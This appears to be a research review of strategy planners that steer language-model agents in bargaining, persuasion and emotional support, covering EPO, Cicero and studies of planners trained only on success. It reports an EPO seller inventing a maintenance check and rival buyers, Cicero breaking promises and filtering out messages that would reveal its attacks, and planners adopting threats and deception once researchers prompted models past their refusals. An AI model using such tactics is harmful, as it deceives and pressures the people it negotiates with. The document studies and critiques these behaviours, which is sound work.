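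After each practice conversation, GPT-4o receives the full text, the strategies and the final score, and lists the strategies that were critical to the result. Each listed strategy gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A strategy's credit is its return divided by the largest return in the conversation. If GPT-4o lists the second and fourth of five strategies and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the credits are about 0.99, 1.00, 0.50, 0.51 and 0. The first strategy gets almost full credit, although GPT-4o did not list it, because both listed strategies came later. Training repeats in rounds, and the improved strategist advises both speakers in the next round of practice.

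Wang and colleagues tested EPO on the hard scenarios in Sotopia. GPT-4o scored how far each speaker had reached its goal, from 0 to 10:

| Planner | GPT-4o writes | Llama-3.1-70B writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain prompting) | 6.27 | 4.98 |
| PPDPP | 6.09 | 4.86 |
| DAT | not possible | 5.11 |
| EPO, untrained strategist | 6.50 | 5.88 |
| EPO, imitation only | 6.76 | 6.96 |
| EPO, reinforcement learning and self-play | 7.78 | 7.48 |

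The gain of 1.51 points over plain prompting with GPT-4o is large, though it comes from a single training run. The low scores for PPDPP and DAT are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues gave PPDPP five options: do nothing, speak, communicate non-verbally, perform an action, or leave. These are the kinds of turn that Sotopia allows, and none is a strategy, so PPDPP's score of 6.09 can't show that written advice is better than a good set of labels. They could not test DAT with GPT-4o because it needs access to a model's internals. With Llama, DAT's lead over plain prompting was only 0.13, but they had trained it on different scenarios from the original study.

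By default, the strategist advised both speakers, and the scores are averages over the two. A high average can come from two speakers finding a deal that suits both. When only one GPT-4o speaker had the trained strategist, that speaker reached its goal less fully than its partner, especially in negotiations and other competitive scenarios. Wang and colleagues suggest that the partner could exploit the strategies visible in the conversation. The score of 7.78 therefore doesn't measure how well EPO would help a company's agent against an unassisted customer, and in a competitive setting EPO might even hurt the agent.

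### A used car and its other buyers

Wang and colleagues include an example negotiation over a used BMW listed at $5,000, in which the trained strategist generates advice for both sides. After the buyer offers $4,300, the strategist generates this advice for the seller: "Mention recent maintenance as value justification and counteroffer." GPT-4o then writes that the car has just had a thorough maintenance check. The scenario describes the car as running without problems but does not mention a maintenance check, so the claim appears to have come from the strategist.

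In the seller's next turn, the strategy is to "create urgency" and offer a little flexibility. GPT-4o writes that other potential buyers have shown interest and that the seller needs to close the deal soon. The scenario doesn't mention other buyers either. This time the language model invented them to carry out the strategist's tactic, much like the seller in the television example who makes up a rival buyer. Wang and colleagues cite creating urgency as an example of the creative strategies that reinforcement learning produced. The strategist's prompt prohibited strategies that break moral rules.

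These two lines are far more useful to an inspector than a label such as counter(4600). The maintenance line identifies a checkable factual claim, and the urgency line names a recognised pressure tactic. But the inspector has to read and judge each line, because the strategist can write one that nobody has seen before. Counting tactics is also harder, because the same one could appear as "create urgency", "mention limited availability" or "encourage a quick decision".

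### Moving a planner to another model

Another advantage of written advice over vectors is that any language model can use it. DAT's matrix and LDPP's adapter each produce vectors for one model, so a developer who switched models would have to retrain the matrix or adapter. EPO's strategist worked with both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, studied this kind of transfer outside persuasion. They trained a small model to write free-form advice to a larger model on each problem, and rewarded it based on the larger model's result. On a test of tax calculations, advice from the untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, while advice from the trained advisor raised it to 76.8%. When they paired the same trained advisor with GPT-5.2, which had not been used in the training, that model's accuracy rose from 67.2%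 to 85.6%. The test set had only 25 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain. On a programming task, the researchers could see some of what the advisor had learned by reading its advice, such as recommending the search command grep over listing files.

*RLPE* (2026) trained an advisor to write prompts for a single model, and its prompts also improved models from other families and one six times larger. *AdviSD* (2026) used written advice during multi-turn tasks, including a travel booking that the frozen model got right only with advice. None of these tasks involves persuasion, but the results make it likely that a developer could train a persuasion strategist on a small model with little compute and then attach it to a much stronger one.

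### Expressiveness and legibility

The test by Ma and colleagues includes labels and written advice with the same writer (GPT-5.5), simulated users and judge. One of their baselines turns a strategy label into an instruction. Another is Ask-an-Expert, which uses free-form advice. Neither involves a trained planner. In emotional support, the judge rated both the person's emotional improvement and the feasibility of the resulting plan of action, from 0 to 4:

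| Channel | Emotional improvement | Feasible plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain prompting) | 2.18 | 2.63 |
| Label turned into an instruction | 2.16 | 1.62 |
| Free-form written advice | 1.96 | 3.09 |

Written advice can include the substance of a plan, such as whom to call first, whereas an instruction to "provide suggestions" leaves this to the language model. That would explain why advice helped with the plan, but not why the label did so much harm. PPDPP's trained planner, which also uses labels, scored 2.44, so the choice of label probably matters as well. In the other two tasks, plain prompting beat both channels, so a richer channel doesn't guarantee better results with a model as capable as GPT-5.5. The share of users who agreed to donate was 45% with plain prompting, 42% with written advice and 40% with labels, differences of only a few conversations out of 100.

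For inspection, the channels differ as follows:

| Channel | What the planner can ask for | What the log shows | Access to the language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | One item from a short list | A name with a known instruction | Text only |
| Vector | Almost any shift in style or content that the model can express | Numbers without known meaning | Internals |
| Written advice | Anything that fits in the allowed text | A readable sentence, possibly a new one | Text only |

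If the planner sends labels, a developer can forbid one by name. If it sends vectors, the developer would first have to find which ones produce the unwanted tactic. If it sends written advice, a person or another model has to judge each sentence, and penalising certain phrases may only teach the planner to use others.

Written advice can also look like an explanation of the planner's choice, though it reveals no more of the reason than a label does. EPO prompts the strategist to reason step by step but output only the strategy, so the log omits the reasons. The strategist could have chosen "Create urgency" because the buyer sounded anxious, because the buyer was close to a deal, or because urgent messages had tended to receive rewards in training. Someone checking whether the agent targets anxious people would need to know which. Asking the strategist to write its reasons as well would not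 settle this, because EPO rewards a strategy when GPT-4o rates it as important to the result, whether or not the stated reason is true.

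## Whether the written message carries out the plan

A planner's choice reaches the user only through the sentence the language model writes, which can depart from the plan in three ways. Suppose the planner in the television sale chooses "give information about the product".

- The model may ignore the act, for instance by asking about the buyer's budget.
- It may carry out the act by objectionable means. "The lamp is new" and "The lamp has a ten-year guarantee" both give information about the product, but if there is no guarantee, the second sentence is a lie.
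- It may carry out the act and add a tactic that nobody planned: "The lamp is new, and two other people are coming to see the set tonight."

Adherence is the degree to which a message carries out the planned act. A high adherence score shows that the model didn't ignore the act, but a false claim about the lamp would score as high as a true one.

### How well models follow an assigned strategy

Most of the planner studies described so far report whether conversations succeeded, not whether each message carried out its act. In *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024) directly measured adherence to the assigned strategy. They cut human conversations from ESConv, each at a random point between the 5th and 23rd turn, then had a model write the supporter's next message using one of 15 strategies, such as "Offer Hope"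 or "Collaborative Planning". The prompt included the strategy's definition.

A RoBERTa classifier predicted which strategy the new message used. If the prediction matched the assigned strategy, the message counted as adherent. The researchers checked 1,000 of the classifier's predictions by hand and found that 93.6% were right.

With a standard prompt, Llama-3-8B followed the strategy in 59.4% of its messages. Llama-2-7B did so in 14.4%, not far above the 1 in 15 (6.7%) expected from a model that ignored the instruction. Madani and colleagues also noticed that replies became more general as the conversation grew longer, whatever the strategy. They suspected that the model gave less attention to the strategy as the amount of other text increased.

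Attention has a technical meaning here. For each token it writes, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, which sets how much that token influences the next step. The researchers averaged the weights that tokens in the reply gave to tokens in the strategy instruction:

SRA = (1 / (M · H · R · S)) Σ A(m, h, r, l)

SRA stands for strategy-relevant attention. A(m, h, r, l) is the attention weight from reply token r to strategy token l in layer m and head h. The sum is over all M layers, H heads, R reply tokens and S strategy tokens.

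They then tried two remedies. One was to move the older part of the conversation into the system message (the instructions at the top of the prompt), next to the strategy, and leave only the latest messages in their usual place. The other was to fine-tune the model on about 37,000 messages written for assigned strategies. The table gives the share of adherent messages, using the better of two arrangements for each shortened prompt:

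| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompt | 14.4% | 59.4% |
| Last five messages left in place | 20.2% | 73.6% |
| Last three messages left in place | 29.5% | 79.8% |
| Last message left in place | 76.5% | 82.1% |
| Fine-tuned, standard prompt | 93.3% | 94.0% |

In the tests on Llama-2, the fine-tuned model kept its adherence as conversations got longer, and leaving only the last message in place gave the steadiest results of any prompt. Attention (SRA) and adherence rose together across the versions, with a correlation of 0.94 for Llama-2 and 0.8 for Llama-3. But attention can't fully explain adherence, because one of the rearranged prompts gave Llama-3 the same SRA as fine-tuning did, with 81.1% adherence compared to 94.0% for fine-tuning.

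The scores for the fine-tuned models are probably too high, because the classifier was trained on the same collection of messages as they were. A model can score well by reproducing the phrases that the classifier associates with each strategy. In one test conversation, the user is worried about finding a job and the strategy is "Collaborative Planning". The fine-tuned Llama-3 suggests that they "work together to come up with a plan", whereas the original model offers help with the application and cover letter. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the original model's reply. Over 500 messages, however, it preferred the fine-tuned Llama-3 in 51% of comparisons and the original in 14%, so fine-tuning did improve the replies overall.

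Two features of the test limit what we can conclude about planners. The test used random strategies, whereas a planner's choices should suit the conversation better and so be easier to follow. Human supporters had also written all the earlier messages, so the test measures the effect of a long history but not how a model drifts over many messages of its own. Unlike fine-tuning, rearranging the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged.

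### Evidence from 2026 models

Llama-3 is now old, and newer models probably follow such instructions better. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), which had three current models act as therapists. It defined ten therapeutic "moves", such as asking a question, challenging a belief and teaching a skill, and compared how often the models and human therapists made each one.

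They did not assign a move for each message. In one condition, they described the ten moves in the prompt. In another, they turned the moves into tools, and the model had to call at least one before it replied, so it named its act before writing. The table shows the average gap between the model's rates and the human rates, in percentage points:

| Model | No list of moves | Moves described in the prompt | Moves as tools |
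| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |

The description alone changed little, but having to choose a move first brought all three models closer to the therapists. When continuing human sessions, the models asked questions in 64% of their turns without the tools and 44% with them, compared with 27% for the therapists. Choosing a move first evidently still affects what current models write. However, these figures compare the overall mix of moves, so they don't measure how often a message matched the tool the model had just called.

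The earlier conversation also strongly influenced what the models wrote. When the models continued human sessions, 7.6% of their turns taught a skill, close to the therapists' 8.3%. When they led sessions from the start, only 0.3% did. They continued exercises that a therapist had begun but rarely started one. A generator may likewise keep following the earlier conversation when its planner specifies a change of direction.

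Some acts are hard to score. Baldo and colleagues measured how well five licensed psychologists agreed when they independently labelled sessions led by human therapists and by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.71 for asking a question, but only 0.34 for challenging a belief and 0.19 for supporting change. An adherence score for challenging a belief means little if experts can't agree on whether a message does it.

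Models also seem to add moves that weren't planned. The prompt told them to do one thing per turn, but their turns averaged 1.26 moves in sessions they led without the tools. A single sentence can serve two purposes, so not every extra move broke the rule. *HEART* (2026) compares emotional support from people and from language models. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement, while people used a more even range of strategies. When a planner selects "Question", the model may therefore write a question surrounded by reassurance.

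### Persuasion that nobody requested

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, April 2026) examined which persuasion techniques models add to their replies when they are not instructed to persuade. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, talked with simulated users about questions from 40 Reddit posts on mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 turns.

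The categories are very broad, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The most common, logical appeal, appeared in 68.9% of turns. One of the examples in the labelling instructions is a step-by-step explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings. Asking a smoker what is different about this attempt to quit counts as "reflective thinking". With definitions this broad, it would be hard to write a helpful reply that contained no technique. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that a label doesn't mean the message is evidently persuasive.

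Individual labels are also unreliable. The instructions asked the labelling model for up to three prominent techniques per turn, though it could return none. Its precision was 58.3% when checked against two human experts, even though a label counted as correct if either expert had used it. The finding that nearly every turn contains at least one listed technique is therefore more reliable than the figure for any particular technique.

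By the same method, 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts contained a technique. Models write longer replies, which leave more room for techniques, and this may explain part of the difference. People were more likely to appeal to negative emotions, and they sometimes used time pressure and threats, which were rare or absent in the models' replies. The audit therefore doesn't show that models manipulate people more than other people do.

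It does suggest that a generator given a harmless act will usually do more than the act requires. Framing, the second most common technique, appeared in 34.3% of turns. A seller told to give information about the television can call it "only ten years old" or "already ten years old". Both are true and fit the label, but they push the buyer in different directions. Encouragement appeared in 19.6% of turns overall and 53.1% of turns about mental health. A log with one label per turn would omit these additions.

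The generator's general instructions also affect its messages. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to convince the user, the rate of framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, and the rate of reflective thinking fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. The prompt for a bargaining or persuasion agent normally states such a goal, so the goal can affect the wording of every message, whichever act the planner selects.

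### How Cicero connects messages to moves

Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is probably the fullest attempt to make an agent's words match its plans. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. On each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then simultaneously submit orders for their armies and fleets. Players often need each other's support to advance, but no agreement is binding.

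*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes a system called Cicero. Its plan for a message is an "intent", which lists the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it tries to get from the recipient, rather than a label such as "reassure". Cicero computes the intent in three steps.

First, it predicts what the other players will do. A network trained on human games estimates the probability τ(a) that a person would choose orders a, given the board and the conversation so far. People who agree to withdraw usually do, but some are lying, so the planner also considers what each player stands to gain. It adjusts the probabilities repeatedly, using

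π(a) ∝ τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected value of the orders to that player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit. Suppose England has agreed to withdraw, and people in that position withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. An attack would be worth 0.1 more to England. If λ is 0.1, the weights are 0.8 for withdrawal and 0.2 × e¹ ≈ 0.54 for attack, so the predicted chance of an attack is 40%. If λ is 0.05, it is 65%.

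Second, the planner chooses Cicero's own orders by maximising

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected value of the orders to Cicero and τ(a) is how likely a person would be to choose them after the same conversation. Here λ is only 0.003. Say Cicero has promised to withdraw, and people who had made that promise would withdraw 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. The second term then favours withdrawal by 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007. If values run from 0 to 1, as they do in one of Cicero's message filters, Cicero will break the promise for any gain above 0.7% of the maximum score. It also doesn't consider how breaking a promise would affect its relationship with the other player in later turns.

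Third, the planner considers orders that the recipient is reasonably likely to accept and picks the ones that would help Cicero most.

The generator is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on almost 13 million messages from human games. The game records include players' messages and orders but not their intentions, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model to infer the intent behind each message. They left out the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied, since a liar's orders don't match the message. The generator then learned to write each human message from the inferred intent, the conversation and the board. If the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the generator may write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

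Diplomacy experts judged messages from 126 situations and found 92.9% consistent with Cicero's plan. A version of the generator given the board but not the plan scored 83.3%. It could hardly score that high without the plan unless many of its messages were too vague to contradict it, so the 92.9% probably includes vague messages too.

### Filters and changes of plan

Cicero writes several candidate messages and passes them through a series of filters. According to Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), the filters are meant to reduce nonsense, maximise value and keep messages consistent with the intents.

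A group of 16 classifiers screens messages for nonsense, such as the wrong place name or a reply that doesn't follow from the conversation. It caught 83% of nonsensical messages in one test and rejected 53% of all messages in tournament games.

Another filter is meant to reject messages that contradict the intent. It checks whether a message would lower the probability of Cicero's planned orders, as estimated by the network that predicts orders from conversations. In a test of 1,013 messages, 20 contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) and also rejected 24% of the other messages. That would leave seven contradictions among about 760 accepted messages, or roughly 1%.

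A third filter estimates how each candidate message would change the recipient's orders and how that change would affect Cicero's position. If eight candidates differ enough in value, it discards the worst three. Its main purpose is to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to the victim. The generator tends to discuss the orders in its intent, so without this filter Cicero's honesty could hurt its chances of winning. Other filters remove insults, repetition and references to things outside the game.

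Cicero recomputes its intents each time it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it submits the orders from its latest intent, which may differ from the intent behind a message it sent a few minutes earlier.

### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The players learned only after the study that one of their opponents was an AI agent.

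These results show that Cicero was good at winning. They don't reveal how much its messages contributed, or how often it kept its word.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". This description rests on Cicero's design, which bases each message on the orders Cicero intends to give at that moment. The researchers acknowledge that it sometimes contradicted its plans. Meta also published an exchange in which Cicero, playing Austria, contradicts its earlier request that Italy move to Venice.

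*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by comparing messages with later moves. The study ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time, the people knew they were playing against AI agents. Before each round of negotiation, they entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they believed were lies.

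A language-processing system extracted the moves mentioned in each message. The researchers counted a broken commitment when a player committed to a move but did not make it. They counted successful persuasion when a player made a move that someone had suggested and that the player had not originally planned.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
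| --- | --- | --- |
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% (53 of 6,960) | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) | 8.6% |
| Person to a person | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% (77 of 13,319) | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than people did, which supports Meta's account. But people thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They may have distrusted Cicero because they often recognised it as a machine, or they may have taken its mistakes for lies. Their suspicions were unreliable in any case, since recipients identified only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other.

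People also reported telling Cicero 273 deliberate lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues give this as 3.7% of all the messages people sent, against 0.6% for lies to other people. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient is more informative, and gives about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people. So people were more willing to lie to Cicero than to each other.

The broken-commitment figures have serious limits. In a manual check, only 51% of the cases the system flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. These errors might not affect people and Cicero equally. The system looks back only one message and misses promises that don't name a move. In one game, a human playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and then betrayed it, but the system did not flag this. It also counts innocent changes of plan as broken commitments. The rates are per message,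 not per promise, so a player who makes few specific promises will look more honest.

The persuasion measure was more accurate: 81% of the cases it flagged were correct, and it found 72% of the real ones. Cicero was only about half as successful as people at persuading other people, yet it won 20 of the 24 games. In another 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication brought an estimated gain of only 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), compared with 2.8 for playing as France instead of Russia. Cicero seems to have won through its choice of moves, so its victories are poor evidence that tying messages to a plan makes an agent more persuasive.

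### How a message can match the plan and still mislead

The most obvious reason a message may not match what Cicero later does is that the plan can change after the message is sent. Suppose Cicero plans to withdraw a fleet and tells England so. Germany then offers to help attack England, and when the planner recomputes, the attack has a higher value, so Cicero attacks. England is misled even though the message was accurate when it passed the filters, and nothing in the published design requires Cicero to send a correction. A log of the intents would show when the plan changed only if it stored every version, not just the final one.

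A message can also leave out the part of the plan that matters to the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues show what Cicero, playing England, writes under different intents. Under one, England moves an army to Norway and a fleet into the Barents Sea to threaten Russia. Cicero tells Germany about both moves, but asks Russia only whether an army in Norway would be a problem. It sends Russia exactly the same message under another intent that doesn't include the Barents Sea move, so Russia can't tell from the message which plan Cicero has.

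An intent in Cicero contains only orders, so it can't be used to check statements such as Cicero saying that it trusts a player or giving a reason for an alliance. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their intents could not control explanations, questions or the strategic release of information. The bargaining label counter(245) has the same limitation.

Messages in Diplomacy are also unusually easy to check, because everyone sees the orders at the end of each turn. In the television sale, no one can tell from the final price whether the lamp had a guarantee or a rival buyer existed. To detect those lies, someone would have to compare the message with facts about the sale that aren't in the strategy log.

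Even a label that sounds honest can produce a misleading message. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without a separate planner or special training. In one experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey how to try to win them over. "Sincere Apology" and "Lie" both worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, although the only targets were copies of one small model. An apology would fully match its label, but the model would be apologising because it was instructed to, and it could attack the same neighbours on the next turn.

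## What planners learn when success is the only reward

A planner rewarded only for success has no incentive to vary its strategies or to avoid threats that work. For example, a 2018 negotiator by He et al. learned to name a price and stick to it. Huang et al. tested four newer planners (PPDPP, TRIP, GDP-Zero and DPDP) on bargaining, emotional support and charity persuasion, using GPT-4.1, LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen-32B as the language models. They found that the planners relied on fewer strategies than a model that picks its own, and that two of them increasingly chose threats and deception when these were available.

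### Measuring variety

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a planner spreads its choices:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of turns in which the planner picks strategy i. Suppose a persuader makes a logical appeal in half its turns, an emotion appeal in a quarter, and a credibility appeal and a personal story in an eighth each. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Using all four equally would give 2 bits, and using only one would give 0. (Huang and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, but it is almost certainly 2. They report one entropy of 4.08, which would take at least 59 strategies with natural logarithms, and PersuasionForGood has only 17 labels.)

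Their second measure is a bias score from Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*. It compares the model's choice at each turn with a reference strategy, which in Kang and colleagues' study came from human conversations. If w_ij is the number of times the model chose strategy i when the reference was j, each strategy has a preference p_i, found by repeating

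p_i ← [Σ_j w_ij p_j / (p_i + p_j)] / [Σ_j w_ji / (p_i + p_j)]

until the values settle. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which can also rank players from match results. The preferences are then scaled to average 1, and the bias score B is their standard deviation:

B = √( Σ_i (p_i − 1)² / N )

where N is the number of strategies. Say there are only two strategies, and a model gives advice 30 times when it should have asked a question, and asks a question 10 times when it should have given advice. Its preference for advice is three times its preference for questions, so the scaled values are 1.5 and 0.5, and B is 0.5. Turns where the model matches the reference cancel out. B therefore measures how lopsided the mistakes are, however many there are.

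Huang and colleagues compare the planner's choices with "contextually appropriate" strategies, but they don't explain who decides what is appropriate in a simulated conversation. Their entropy figures are therefore easier to interpret than their bias scores.

### How much the planners narrowed

These are the results with GPT-4.1. Each cell gives the bias score and then the entropy:

| Method | Persuasion | Emotional support | Bargaining |
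| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompting | 1.02 / 2.08 | 1.38 / 1.32 | 1.22 / 1.59 |
| Prompted to reason first | 0.89 / 3.84 | 1.38 / 1.63 | 1.38 / 3.00 |
| PPDPP | 2.92 / 0.26 | 1.61 / 1.28 | 1.64 / 1.30 |
| TRIP | 1.51 / 1.39 | 1.80 / 1.20 | 2.51 / 1.29 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.20 / 1.91 | 1.20 / 0.61 | 1.52 / 1.57 |
| DPDP | 1.20 / 1.94 | 1.32 / 1.04 | 1.44 / 1.48 |

The most extreme case is PPDPP in persuasion, with an entropy of 0.26. If it used only two strategies, it would have picked one of them about 96% of the time. By comparison, an entropy of 2.08 corresponds to using about four strategies equally often.

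In all 36 combinations of four planners, three tasks and three language models, entropy was lower than with plain prompting, though sometimes by very little. The bias score was higher in 29. The seven exceptions all involve GDP-Zero or DPDP, the two planners that search, and six of them are in emotional support. But search did not always keep the bias score down. In bargaining with LLaMA, the score was 2.32 for GDP-Zero and 2.18 for DPDP, compared with 1.74 for TRIP and 1.21 for plain prompting.

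The two measures can also give conflicting results. In emotional support with GPT-4.1, GDP-Zero had a lower bias score than plain prompting but less than half the entropy. This is possibly because search ends these conversations early, as it did in He and colleagues' tests of DPDP, and an agent that finishes in two turns has few chances to use other strategies.

Evidence from human conversations makes it doubtful that one strategy works best for charity persuasion, so a planner's narrow set of strategies is hard to justify there. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used language models to label all 10,600 persuader turns in PersuasionForGood with a scheme of 41 strategies. The persuaders used an average of 4.4 different strategies per conversation, and the categories of strategy they used explained very little of who donated (a pseudo-R² of about 0.015,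 where 0 means no predictive value). If the choice of strategy matters so little with people, a planner that settles on one has probably learned a quirk of its simulated donor.

A separate planner does not by itself cause narrowing. Kang and colleagues trained a planner on human labels, with no reward for success, and had ChatGPT follow its choices. ChatGPT's bias score fell from 1.38 to 0.36, and the share of replies that annotators rated as failing the distressed person fell from 16.7% to 8.0%. The training data contained equal numbers of examples of each strategy, which must have helped.

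### The influence of the simulated user

Huang and colleagues tested every combination of the three language models as generator, simulated user and reward model to find out which role shapes a planner's preferences. With 27 combinations for each of four planners on each of three tasks, they ran 324 experiments.

They compared the resulting strategy choices with a convergence score, which is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

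C = 1 − [H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2]

P and Q are the shares of each strategy in two experiments, and M is the average of P and Q. C is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the two experiments have no strategies in common. Suppose a planner makes counter-offers in 90% of its turns and asks questions in 10% with one simulated seller, and does the reverse with another. M is then an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. P and Q each have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so C is 0.47.

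In bargaining, changing the model that played the seller gave convergence scores of 0.2 to 0.4, while changing only the generator or only the reward model gave 0.6 to 0.8. In emotional support, changing the simulated user gave scores of 0.1 to 0.3. The simulated user had the most influence on which strategies the planner preferred, which makes sense because the user's replies determine whether the conversation succeeds. If one seller model lowers its price whenever the buyer mentions the market, a planner that practises against it will learn to mention the market.

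The reward model results are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues report convergence of 0.4 in persuasion and 0.8 in emotional support, but then explain why reward models should agree more in persuasion, where the reported convergence is lower.

The experiment shows that the strategies the planner uses most depend on who plays the user. It gives weaker evidence that the simulated user causes the narrowing, because two sellers could produce planners that are equally narrow but rely on different strategies. Low convergence also isn't always a fault, since a good planner should behave differently with different people. The experiment would be more informative if people had played the user in one condition.

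### Personas and rewards for variety

Practice with varied users had improved TRIP's results in simulations by Zhang and colleagues. But when Huang and colleagues gave the simulated users different personalities and decision-making styles, the bias score rose in all 36 combinations, by 0.28 on average. The largest rise was from 1.20 to 2.17, for GDP-Zero in emotional support with GPT-4.1. (Their discussion attributes a rise of this size to PPDPP, which rose by only 0.05 in that setting.)

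They suggest that personas make users more predictable. A donor whose profile calls for logical thinking might always respond well to credibility appeals, and a planner can learn to exploit this. However, a note to their table reports no statistically significant difference between planners with and without personas. The bias rose with personas in all 36 cases, which is unlikely to be chance, though the cases are not independent because they share models and planners. It is safer to conclude only that personas did not reduce the bias. In the main comparison, TRIP used personas and the other planners did not. Without personas, TRIP's bias score in bargaining with GPT-4.1 was 1.87 instead of 2.51.

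Another option is to reward variety directly. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) does this with two terms:

D_KL(Q_t ‖ P_{t−1}) and H(Q_t)

Q_t is the mix of ten empathy tactics in the current reply, and P_{t−1} is the mix in the preceding context. The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is larger when the reply uses tactics that were rare in that context, and the second is larger when the reply combines several tactics. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead combines a reward for accurate strategy choices with one based on the model's confidence.

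A planner can vary its strategies and still be unethical. If it divided its turns equally among threats, shaming, deception and coercion, its entropy would be 2 bits, close to the 2.08 bits for plain prompting in persuasion.

### Adding threats and deception to the action set

In their last experiment, Huang and colleagues added inappropriate tactics to the ordinary strategies:

- In bargaining, the additions included threats, aggressive demands and subjective criticism. (The paper announces four tactics but names only these three.)
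- In emotional support, they were minimising the problem, interrupting, confronting and directing.
- In persuasion, they were excessive solicitation, coercion, shaming and deception.

Deception and coercion are far more serious than the other tactics. Telling a distressed person what to do may be poor support without being manipulative, and a buyer who calls a sofa ugly may sincerely think so.

The language models did not reliably follow such instructions, so the researchers had to prompt them past their refusals. In a check of 100 samples from each dataset, the models then followed the instructions 85.7% of the time in bargaining, 81.3% in emotional support and 84.5% in persuasion. A strategy log from this experiment would therefore overstate how often the agent used the tactics.

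Huang and colleagues trained two planners for ten epochs (passes through the training material), using GPT-4.1 to run the simulation. Both planners chose the inappropriate tactics increasingly often, and simulated success tended to rise as well. They report that planners that relied on threats closed more deals than those that mostly used appropriate strategies. In emotional support, directing and minimising were associated with higher success, which the reward model scored by whether the person seemed better by the end of the session.

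The experiment shows that rewarding success did not stop these planners from adopting bad tactics. It is less clear whether the reward favoured bad tactics in particular. The human conversations that PPDPP first learns from contain no examples labelled with the added tactics, so a planner of this type would probably choose them rarely at first, and any new option that sometimes works could become more common. A useful control would have been to add the same number of harmless new strategies and see whether their use rose as fast. Success also normally improves during training, so the rise in both curves doesn't prove that the tactics caused the improvement.

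The prompting may also have affected what the planner learned, because it kept the generator from refusing. Otherwise, choosing "deception" would sometimes have produced a refusal or an honest message, and might have earned the planner less reward. The experiment therefore tests a system in which the generator's own safeguards no longer work properly.

### A sofa for $420

Huang and colleagues print one of the bargaining conversations. The buyer wants a sofa and loveseat, and the planner's label for each message appears beside it:

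| Label | What the buyer writes | Seller's next price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counter | Offers $380 with pickup this week | $550 |
| Subjective Criticism | Calls the style bulky and the fabric dated | $520 |
| Threat Making | Warns that the seller may end up paying movers | $500 |
| Inform | Claims that similar sets recently sold for about $430 | $480 |
| Aggressive Demands | Offers $420 in cash as a final price | $450 |
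| Counter-noprice | Says $450 is above the buyer's limit | $430 |
| Threat Making | Demands $420 now or no deal | $420 |

The researchers present this as a case of psychological pressure forcing the price down, and blame the seller model's compliance. The seller is clearly compliant, since it makes four more concessions after describing $500 as "the least I prefer".

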